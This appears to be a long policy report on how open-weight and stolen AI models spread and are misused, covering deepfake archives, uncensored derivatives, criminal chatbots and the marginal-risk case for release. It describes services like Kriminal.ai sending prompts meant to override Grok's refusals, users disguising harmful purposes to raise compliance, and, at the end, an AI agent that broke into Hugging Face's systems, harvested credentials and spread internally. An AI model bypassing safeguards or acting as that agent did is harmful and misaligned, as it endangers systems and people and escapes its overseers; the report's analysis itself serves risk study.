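404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users started organising an archive on the chat service Discord before the ban. Hundreds of people joined, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had recorded at least 50,000 deleted models, and 404 Media used their list to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

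That is about a tenth of the minimum number deleted. It is a low estimate of how many survived, since people may have kept private copies or used other sites. The archivists gave the Hugging Face pages generic names such as "Test model", so searching there for a celebrity's name didn't find them. People instead used a separate website to look up models by old name, old address or hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents).

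The ban probably still reduced casual use, because people browsing Civitai would no longer come across these models. 404 Media didn't measure how many people used them before or after the ban. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find exact copies, but compressing or editing a file changes its hash. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions, and its policy didn't explicitly prohibit models of real people.

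The case is an imperfect guide to stolen weights. Most of the uploaders had presumably made the models themselves or obtained them openly, so no owner was trying to recover them. The models were also small additions to image models, and were far easier to store in bulk than a frontier language model.

People don't always need advance warning to preserve a released model, however. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft withdrew its language model WizardLM 2 a few hours after release, but several people had already copied and reposted it, which was enough to keep it available.

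### Who would stay away

Legal threats and public disapproval affect some participants far more than others.

| Actor | Legal pressure | Pressure from reputation | Work they would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosts | Strong: they have offices, assets and a duty to handle notices | Strong: customers, investors and payment companies can leave | Storage, search and paid access |
| Other companies | Strong: the owner can find and sue them | Strong if their use is visible | Server software, chip support and large fine-tunes |
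| Universities | Strong | Strong: researchers normally name the models they use | Published methods and tests |
| Anonymous hobbyists | Weak unless someone identifies them | Weak: some peers admire leaks | Little |
| Criminals | Weak: they already accept legal risk | Very weak | Nothing |
| States | Weak at home | Some diplomatic cost if exposed | Nothing they can do in secret |

The ratings are judgements, and people within each group will differ. Stanford researchers, for example, discussed Alpaca's weights with Meta before deciding whether to release them, while anonymous users said they would repost Miqu regardless of what Hugging Face did.

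Companies have lawyers check even lawful models. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, warns that some licences forbid using a model, its outputs or its derivatives to build a competitor. A company that worries about such terms is unlikely to build a product openly on stolen weights.

Trade secret law constrains foreign governments less. US law applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if part of the offence takes place in the United States. A theft from an American server would probably qualify, but a court can't easily punish officials who stay in their own country. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A stolen model could also run on such a network, with no outside host to receive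 a takedown notice or detect unusual traffic.

### Which work depends on them

Hobbyists would continue the work they can do alone. With tools they already have, they can convert a small model, compress it, remove its refusals and share it by torrent. NovelAI's model and Miqu were small enough for most of this, so objections from companies made little difference.

Work on a frontier-sized model depends much more on companies and other organisations that the law can reach. Work on Kimi K3, for example, relied on a rented cloud machine, server software prepared with vLLM, and commercial hosts. Even llama.cpp's core team now works for Hugging Face, and the team might refuse to add support for an architecture known only from stolen files. Others could add the code to an unofficial version, as volunteers did for K3, but fewer people would find it.

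Hobbyists could still rent processors without telling the cloud company what they were running. A well-publicised leak would make this riskier, because the company could look for files of a known size or hash, though a newly compressed copy would evade such a simple check. Hobbyists would still have to pay for the processors, and anonymous volunteers would have trouble raising money for a model that payment companies refused to support.

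Legal pressure therefore limits the ecosystem most where a model is hardest to run.

### Lawful models that officials distrust

American companies can lawfully download and use Chinese open-weight models, so these models help to show how distrust limits spread when use is legal. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report warning against using them. They compared the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

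In an April letter to Airbnb, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) also accused Chinese laboratories of taking capabilities from American systems by distillation and redistributing "those stolen capabilities" as open weights. Distillation is training on another model's answers, so the accusation doesn't mean that the laboratories have copies of American weights.

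American companies have adopted Chinese models anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a House report that Chinese models received 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each of 25 Chinese model families it deployed. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that the companies had broken the law.

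Price seems to have mattered more than political disapproval. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery predicts that companies will keep ignoring security in favour of lower initial costs. The House report was two weeks old in early December 2026, so it is too soon to know whether it will change what companies do.

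Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer identified it. A company could try to hide a stolen base model in the same way. But outsiders can recognise a renamed model, as this developer did, and a company whose weights were stolen would have much more reason to look. If customers could demand the "AI bill of materials" that the chairs recommend, a list of the models inside a product, a company would have to lie to them to hide a stolen model.

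Distrust alone is therefore a weak barrier when a model is lawful, cheap and good. A company that used stolen weights would also risk a lawsuit or prosecution, and it couldn't rely on openly supported software and hosts. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months. If a court ordered a company to stop using a stolen model, the company might have to do so at once.

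### A stolen frontier model

The argument that stigma would contain a stolen frontier model is strongest for ordinary businesses. Many of them could pay the developer for access to the same model. Using the stolen copy might save money, but running it would be expensive, and the legal risk could outweigh the savings. A business that wanted its own copy of a model could choose a lawful open one instead.

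The people with the most reason to want the stolen copy would be those the developer had banned, those who wanted to use the model without monitoring, and those in countries the developer didn't serve. Many of them would care little about the developer's disapproval. Their demand would be even stronger if the developer had withheld the model because it was dangerous, since nobody outside the company could buy access.

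A leak of a far more capable model would also bring stronger enforcement. The owner could afford to sue, and a government might treat the leak as a security matter. Both could press cloud companies, hosts and payment processors to cut off anyone working on the model. None of the three leaks led to a campaign like this, so judging from them probably underestimates how strong enforcement could be. Civitai's ban shows that payment companies can make a host change its rules, but also that users can quickly organise to get around the change.

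People may want a stolen model for only a short time. The House report cites an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Once a lawful model can do the same work, most people have little reason to take risks for a stolen one. Delaying a leaked model's spread by several months could therefore prevent much of its use, even if the file never disappears.

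Stigma has almost no effect on a theft that nobody knows about. The thief is limited instead by the legal risk to each potential helper. Someone asked to fix the software or rent the machines would usually learn enough to become liable, and could report the theft instead. US law protects that person from trade secret liability for disclosing the secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime.

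## What documented misuse says about the ecosystem's part

People who misuse AI models already accept some legal risk, so they choose a model mostly for how well it works and how easily they can get it. They can run a developer's published weights unchanged, run someone else's derivative, send requests to a company that hosts an open-weight model, or bypass the safeguards on a closed one. The ecosystem supplies the derivatives and the hosting, and misusing a closed model doesn't require open weights.

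### Software built on modified models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* covers GitHub as well as the Hugging Face Hub. 10a Labs searched GitHub for model names, application keywords and topic tags, and found 44,705 candidate projects. It kept the 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model with its refusals removed. About 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% process documents. The rest include tools for role-play, story-writing and coding.

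10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or other content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous. As with the models, an AI classifier did the sorting and nobody checked the results. The two groups are hard to tell apart even for a person, because a tool for testing a company's own network can look much like one for breaking into somebody else's.

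An earlier, smaller search by Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications. Two security professionals reviewed by hand the 229 GitHub applications it found that used models without safeguards, and judged only 14, or 6%, to be malicious, all of them for role-play or storytelling. Part of the difference may be that Lin and colleagues searched only for model names, while 10a Labs also used application keywords, which could have turned up more hacking tools. In both studies, most of the public projects were not plainly malicious.

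Few of these projects seem to have many users. The 1,643 applications had a little over 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) between them. More than a third of the stars went to 109 projects built on models from the one producer whose work redistributors copied so heavily. The remaining projects averaged about five stars.

### Why the number of applications grew

Only 14% of the applications mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face, while 43% mention Ollama. Ollama has its own registry, so a user can download and start a listed model with one command. The Dolphin family powers 499 of the applications, or 30%, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Dolphin's presence in Ollama's registry and secondarily to the number of models its creator has published.

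The timing also suggests that convenience mattered more than the supply of models. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool for removing refusals appeared and the number of modified models jumped, so a shortage of modified models can't have been holding developers back.

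10a Labs credits the growth to Ollama's maturing as a way to distribute models, but it doesn't identify what changed in mid-2025. Ollama is also popular with people who run ordinary models, so the 43% may only reflect how people run any model at home. Several other things could have produced the same rise:

- AI coding assistants made it quicker to write software of every kind.
- Small open-weight models improved, which made applications built on them more useful.
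- Authors may have deleted some older projects before 10a Labs looked, which would make the early counts too low.

10a Labs did not compare this growth with the growth in projects built on unmodified models over the same months. If the number of those projects also grew about fivefold, the cause probably had little to do with modified models in particular.

### Paid services and underground forums

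Lin and colleagues also studied websites that advertise unrestricted chatbots. They found 188 candidates, identified the models behind 65 of them, and confirmed that 52 used at least one model without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers count sexual role-play as malicious, though much of it may involve only fictional adults and harm nobody.

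These services relied heavily on derivatives. The most common model, used by 18 of them, was MythoMax, a hobbyist's 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. Ten used lzlv, the hobbyist model that wolfram merged with Miqu. But 71% of the services also offered closed models or models with safeguards, so many operators seem to use whatever suits the customer.

Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service with over 14,000 active users, shows that one product can depend on many people's work. Lin and colleagues worked out from users' discussions that two of its models were renamed copies of Dolphin models. Mistral and Meta had published the original weights, Dolphin's creator had removed the refusals, and Muah.AI sold access to compressed copies in GGUF format. Some customers created role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The company's rules prohibit such prompts, and it had begun to remove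 them. Customers on more expensive plans could also use closed models, including GPT-4.

On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings that mentioned models without safeguards. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT, whose seller claimed to use GPT-J-6B. The research group EleutherAI had published that model without refusal training, so the seller would not have needed anyone to remove refusals. In the other twelve, experienced users gave beginners instructions, and sometimes scripts, for building their own substitutes for paid criminal chatbots. Criminals get the same kind of volunteer help as the hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA. The researchers searched by model name, so they missed any seller who kept the name secret.

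### Image models made to depict real people

With image models, the derivative itself is often the harmful product. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Civitai for models that their makers had tagged "celebrity" and found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were low-rank adapters, which are add-ons for base models such as Stable Diffusion. In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers labelled 15,349 models by hand and found about 2,080 made to depict real people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent.

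The base model alone would often be little use for this purpose, because many of the people depicted are not well known. More than 1,000 of the Civitai models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A general image model was probably trained on few or no pictures of such a person, so the add-on has to supply the likeness.

Making an add-on takes only a good home computer and a small set of photographs. Someone targeting one person could do it alone with public software, but most users didn't need to, because they could download a model someone else had made. The average model was downloaded about 430 times. Only 2,804 uploaders posted the models, and half of them posted just one, though the number went as high as 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since Civitai's users tipped the makers only about $1,500 in total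 for all these models.

Along with easier software, new base weights contributed to the rise in harmful derivatives. Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an image model called Flux. By December, 44.3% of new Flux add-ons in the researchers' sample depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the growth to Flux's better images and the low cost of fine-tuning it.

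The choice of site seems to matter too. Models of real people made up 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample. Hugging Face then prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, while Civitai allowed models of real people as long as the sample pictures were not suggestive. Civitai was also more popular with people who make image models, so the rules may explain only part of the difference. The study predates Civitai's ban on models of real people.

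The researchers made no images with the models, and nobody knows how many images other people made. One download could lead to thousands of images or to none.

### Criminal services that resell closed models

Kriminal.ai is a chatbot sold openly to cybercriminals for $12.99 to $99 a month. Its operators claimed it was not just somebody else's model with the safeguards bypassed. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown examined the website's code and found that Kriminal had no model of its own (*How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*). It sent its customers' requests to Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, with instructions meant to override Grok's refusals.

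The evidence that Kriminal used Grok is good, because the code listed Grok as the main model and the chatbot also named Grok when researchers questioned it. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, but Todd points out in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that nothing else confirms this and that the code doesn't show how Kriminal got access. For some tasks Kriminal used two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, through OpenRouter, so it paid others to run even its open models.

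Kriminal's website claims 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if those numbers are true, they average only eight messages per user. According to SiliconANGLE, xAI's rules prohibit bypassing Grok's safeguards and reselling its output.

Other criminal services work in much the same way. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of 2025, found that most sold ways around the safeguards of commercial models, and that models built by criminals were "notably absent". One service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for what it called an unrestricted model running on its own machines, but the evidence suggested that it used a mainstream model from a company such as Google. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two more criminal chatbots, one built on Grok and the other on a Mistral model.

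Criminals have a practical reason to prefer closed models. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that none of the unrestricted models on Hugging Face was as powerful as a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini. They wrote before Kimi K3 was released, so the advantage of closed models may be smaller now.

The same review lists five malware programs that use an AI model to write code during an attack. Three used closed models and one used a model hosted on Hugging Face. The fifth, which downloaded an open-weight model of about 11 gigabytes to each infected computer, turned out to be an academic prototype. A company that notices malware depending on its service can cut it off immediately. Malware that downloads its own model avoids this, but such a large download is easy to spot.

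### Attack software that works with any model

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns programs that were originally made to test defences and that let an AI agent work through an attack by itself. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because these programs were widely available, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

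The NCSC gave no figures for how many attackers use open models and how many buy resold access to closed ones. It also didn't distinguish between attackers who run an open model themselves and those who use one hosted by someone else. Its warning is therefore evidence that open models help attackers, but not that attackers depend on them.

The most prominent of the programs, Artex, can use any language model, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Its developer published it on GitHub in August 2026 and removed it after attackers had used it, but, like a model with its refusals removed, it remained available. The FBI says it continues to spread through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition.

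Artex appeared shortly before the rise that the NCSC describes, so free software may have contributed more to that rise than any new set of weights. But models also improved during the year, and the NCSC didn't try to separate the two effects. An attacker with resold access to a closed model, or with a stolen model, can use software like Artex just as well, so it doesn't belong only to the ecosystem around open-weight models.

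The agency said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their activity was easy to detect for now, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of it.

### Whether misuse needs the refusals removed

An ordinary model will often help if the user hides the purpose of a request. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports on a test in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to terrorism-related requests. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. Two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100%.

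Removing refusals therefore makes a model much more reliable for a malicious user, but someone without such a derivative can still get a lot of help. The test allowed only one attempt per request, so a persistent user would probably do better than 42%.

The developer may not have trained the model to refuse some uses at all. The article also describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits. An attacker who wanted K3 for that would need a host or a very expensive server, but not a modified copy.

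### Which kind of access each case involved

| Evidence | Published weights, unchanged | Derivative | Open model on an outside host | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub applications | Not counted | All, by definition | Some | Not counted |
| Unrestricted chat websites | Some | Most | Unknown | Offered by some as an extra |
| Image models of real people | Needed as the base | All | Not studied | Not studied |
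| WormGPT | Yes, according to its seller | No | No | No |
| Kriminal.ai | No | No | For some tasks | For most tasks |
| Five malware programs | One, an academic prototype | None | One | Three |
| Attacks described by the NCSC | Possible | Possible | Possible | Yes, through resellers |

Derivatives matter most for sexual content and pictures of real people. Small models are good enough to produce this material, and closed services often block it. Hacking services more often rely on closed models, probably because hacking is harder and customers will pay for a more capable model.

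If nobody had made derivatives of the image models, each user would have had to train an add-on, and many probably wouldn't have bothered. Kriminal.ai, however, relied mostly on Grok and would have lost little without open-weight models.

### Misuse that leaves no public trace

None of these sources measures harm, since a GitHub project or a downloaded model may never have been used. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) reports 22 million downloads in 30 days for 6,644 models whose uploaders label them as unrestricted, and presents this as malicious AI moving offline. But people also use such models for fiction and ordinary conversation, and download counts include automated requests. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads in total for a larger set of models in 2025. Either use has grown very quickly since then, or automated requests make up much of the new figure.

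Investigators' findings also depend on where they can look. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that Anthropic identified 832 accounts that had misused its models, 67.3% of them to write malware. Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and the law firm adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid this monitoring. Public records therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models, though nobody can say by how much.

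Studies of Hugging Face and GitHub have a different bias because they cover only what people choose to publish. A criminal group that fine-tunes a model for its own use has no reason to post it.

Court cases can show which tools people used, but they take time. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, and it doesn't divide the cases between open and closed models.

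None of the cases here is known to involve secretly stolen weights. That is only weak evidence that such misuse doesn't happen, because victims of fraudulent emails or malware usually can't tell which model the attacker used.

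## Which actors gain from release when some could steal

Some supporters of open models say that capable adversaries will steal the best closed models anyway, so publishing them adds little risk. The strength of this argument depends on who would gain from a release and how soon they could otherwise get a similar model.

### Meta's argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in July 2024, in an essay published with Llama 3.1. He was answering people who wanted American companies to close their models so that China couldn't get them. In the passage that Siegler quotes, Zuckerberg wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from making it harder. (Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 gigabytes, would fit on a one-terabyte drive.) If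 every model were closed, he expected that a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while startups, universities and small businesses would not.

This argument concerns states. Zuckerberg made a separate argument about less capable wrongdoers, summarised by TIME, that doesn't depend on theft. He wrote that governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep such people in check, as long as everyone has similar models.

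In Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and other organisations that support release wrote that closed models "can be breached" and that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. They also acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose author is neutral on the issue, describes supporters as believing that bad people will get such models regardless, while good people can use them for defence.

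Meta has become more selective about releasing model weights since 2024. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he now defends open models mainly as a way to stop a few institutions from controlling advanced AI. The day the essay appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer, and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, apparently without publishing its weights. A company that thought theft inevitable would have little security reason to hold back the stronger model, though it could have commercial reasons.

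### Replies to Meta

Lennart Heim, a policy researcher, responded to Zuckerberg's 2024 essay within days. thezvi's *Llama Llama-3-405B?* quotes his reply. Heim pointed out that a thief keeps a stolen model hidden to exploit it, whereas a public release spreads it worldwide, including to people not working for any state. He also thought developers could defend their weights, which he considered easier to protect than code or ideas because a file of hundreds of gigabytes is harder to take unnoticed.

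thezvi adds that Zuckerberg assumed adversaries would steal the models and then keep them secret, even from America's allies. If nobody can protect a model, thezvi argues, then developers should worry about building a dangerous one in the first place, because it will reach the wrong people whatever they decide about release. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, put the objection more bluntly to TIME, saying Zuckerberg's answer to easy theft was to "just give it to them for free".

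Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes two threats in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's, and he considers it irrelevant whether that government publishes them. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones for this threat. He opposes a ban on open models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

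Amodei and Zuckerberg therefore partly agree about states but disagree about all other actors. How likely a state is to steal the weights doesn't help settle that disagreement.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to test claims about marginal risk, or what a release adds to existing risks. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and follows six steps:

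1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An assessor can compare release with the present or with an imagined alternative, such as selling access to the same model without publishing it. The argument that the model would be "stolen anyway" assumes an alternative in which the adversary already has it, so by definition release adds almost nothing for that adversary. But the assessor's first step is to name the actors, and those who could not have stolen the model would not have the weights without release.

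Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts make them easily. The judgement on vulnerabilities is now out of date, because it rested partly on finding no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully, and models have become far better at hacking since.

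The test doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish. It also covers only risks that somebody has thought of. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations in 2026 still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. They add that a comparison on release day isn't conclusive, because people may later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its protections.

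### Three groups and how fast they find substitutes

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns part of this test into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and must decide whether to publish the weights. Three groups could use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, organised criminal groups and well-funded competitors, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the weights.
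- Opportunistic adversaries have few resources, and their numbers grow as access gets cheaper.
- Distributed defenders are the many independent software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems.

A substitute is any model good enough for the task. An actor might steal or distil the withheld model, build another, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign release. Each route provides a substitute at some yearly rate, and these rates add up to λ. The average wait for a substitute is 1 ÷ λ years. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These values are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data.

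With a constant rate, the chance that an actor still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to an actor who can use it, then:

what release adds at time *t* = *q* × exp(−λ*t*)

Release guarantees that an actor gets the model, but the actor gains only if it would otherwise still be without one. Opportunists have little chance of stealing the model or building a substitute, so Commey considers a λ near zero for them.

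| Time after release | Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | Defenders (λ = 0.70) | Opportunists (λ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | about *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | about *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | about *q* |

At one year, release adds most to the opportunists and least to the sophisticated adversaries, who would probably have found a substitute by then. But the sophisticated adversaries still gain a good deal. For their gain to fall below 0.05*q* at one year, λ would have to be about 3, an average wait of only four months. The argument that the weights would be "stolen anyway" therefore depends on how soon a theft would happen, as well as on whether one ever would.

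The better a laboratory protects its weights, the more their release adds. Suppose theft accounts for 0.30 of the sophisticated adversaries' λ of 0.95. Preventing all theft would reduce λ to 0.65, and release would then add 0.52*q* at one year instead of 0.39*q*.

The table assumes *q* is equal for everyone, but it may not be. In Commey's main example, the model is worth 1.10 to sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 to defenders, so at one year release adds nearly the same amount for both, 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were worth five times as much to the attacker, the attacker could gain more from release even with a much higher λ.

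### If a state already has the model

Commey also considers the case that suits Zuckerberg's argument best, in which a state adversary already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the weights then does nothing to reduce that state's capability. Publishing them with safeguards is still better only if:

other yearly benefits + yearly harm that defenders prevent − yearly harm by opportunists > 0.35 × one-time loss

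The one-time loss covers lasting damage that occurs because nobody can recall the copies. Commey's discount rate of 0.35 converts it into a yearly loss. Suppose the other benefits are worth 0.2 a year, defenders prevent 0.3 of harm, opportunists cause 0.4, and the one-time loss is 0.5. The left side is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the right side is 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, so withholding is better even though the state already has the model. If opportunists caused only 0.3 of harm, the left side would be 0.2 and publishing would be better.

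Commey's computer runs also suggest that the amount of opportunistic misuse matters more to the decision than the speed of sophisticated adversaries such as states. Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanently withholding the weights came out best in 25.3% of the combinations with the slowest sophisticated adversaries and 12.9% of those with the fastest. The share rose from 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% of those with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show how considering only theft can leave out the larger part of the problem.

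### The delay before a published model is useful

The basic version of the model assumes that everyone can use the weights as soon as the laboratory publishes them. The long effort to get Kimi K3 running shows why this is unrealistic. Commey's extended version therefore adds a lag, *ℓ*, between the release of the weights and effective use. An actor gains the capability when the lag ends or a substitute arrives, whichever comes first.

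Release then adds nothing until the lag ends, and *q* × exp(−λ*t*) afterwards. The model represents the ecosystem through this lag, which compressed copies, runtimes, guides and hosting all shorten. Commey applies the lag to sophisticated adversaries and defenders but not to opportunists, who begin misuse at once in the model.

Commey's paper does not apply the lag to opportunists, but the table below does, because these actors are the least able to run a large model without help. It shows how many extra months of use an average member of each group gains from release during the first year, with the same rates as before and a λ of zero for opportunists.

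| Lag | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists (extension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 months | 8.6 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 5.1 months | 5.9 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 3.0 months | 3.6 months | 6 months |
| 1 year or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of the table gives all three groups the same lag, but the ecosystem would shorten it more for some than for others. A state with its own engineers and data centre might save a few weeks. An opportunist who would never get the file to run might gain almost nothing from the weights alone, but might be able to use a hosted copy on the first day, which would move them from the bottom row of the table to the top.

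Thieves also need time to get stolen weights running. Commey counts a substitute only once an actor can use it, so λ already includes this delay. A thief who gets little help from public tools waits longer, and so has a lower λ and would gain more if the laboratory published the model.

The lag also affects whether defenders gain an advantage. Under Commey's main assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was only better than giving selected defenders early access if defenders in general could put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries could. Publishing the weights to everyone at once doesn't ensure this.

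The main example in Commey's model also assumes that the safeguards that come with published weights prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, although sophisticated adversaries can remove them. That figure looks high for a popular model if anyone can download a copy with the refusals already removed.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the gap between open and closed models at hacking at four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but that estimate covered abilities in general.

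AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and its networks had no defenders.

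A stolen model is less valuable when its lead over open models is shorter. If a thief takes a model on the day of its release and needs two months to get it working, the delay uses up 20% to 33% of a lead of six to ten months, but 29% to 50% of a lead of four to seven months. An open model of similar ability might also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

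The gap could still be larger for the best models. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found K3 significantly below the newest closed models, although The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2. However, the House report's example of a Zhipu model matching Mythos Preview after five months falls within AISI's range.

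The same gap weakens the assumption that opportunists have a λ near zero, since they can wait for another developer to publish a comparable model. Commey cautions that a gap between release dates is not the same as the time an actor needs to get a substitute. As a rough illustration, an average wait of six months would give opportunists a λ of 2, so release would add only 0.14*q* at one year instead of nearly *q*. They would still gain almost the full *q* in the first weeks, before most defenders had prepared.

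Other developers' open releases reduce the marginal risk of publishing a model only if they will soon include one as good. A developer whose model is well ahead of every open model can't rely on this, because its own release would be what makes that level of capability public.

### What defenders gain

Most defenders can't legally steal a model or buy access from a criminal reseller, so a published model may be their only alternative to a developer's service. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a company machine, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

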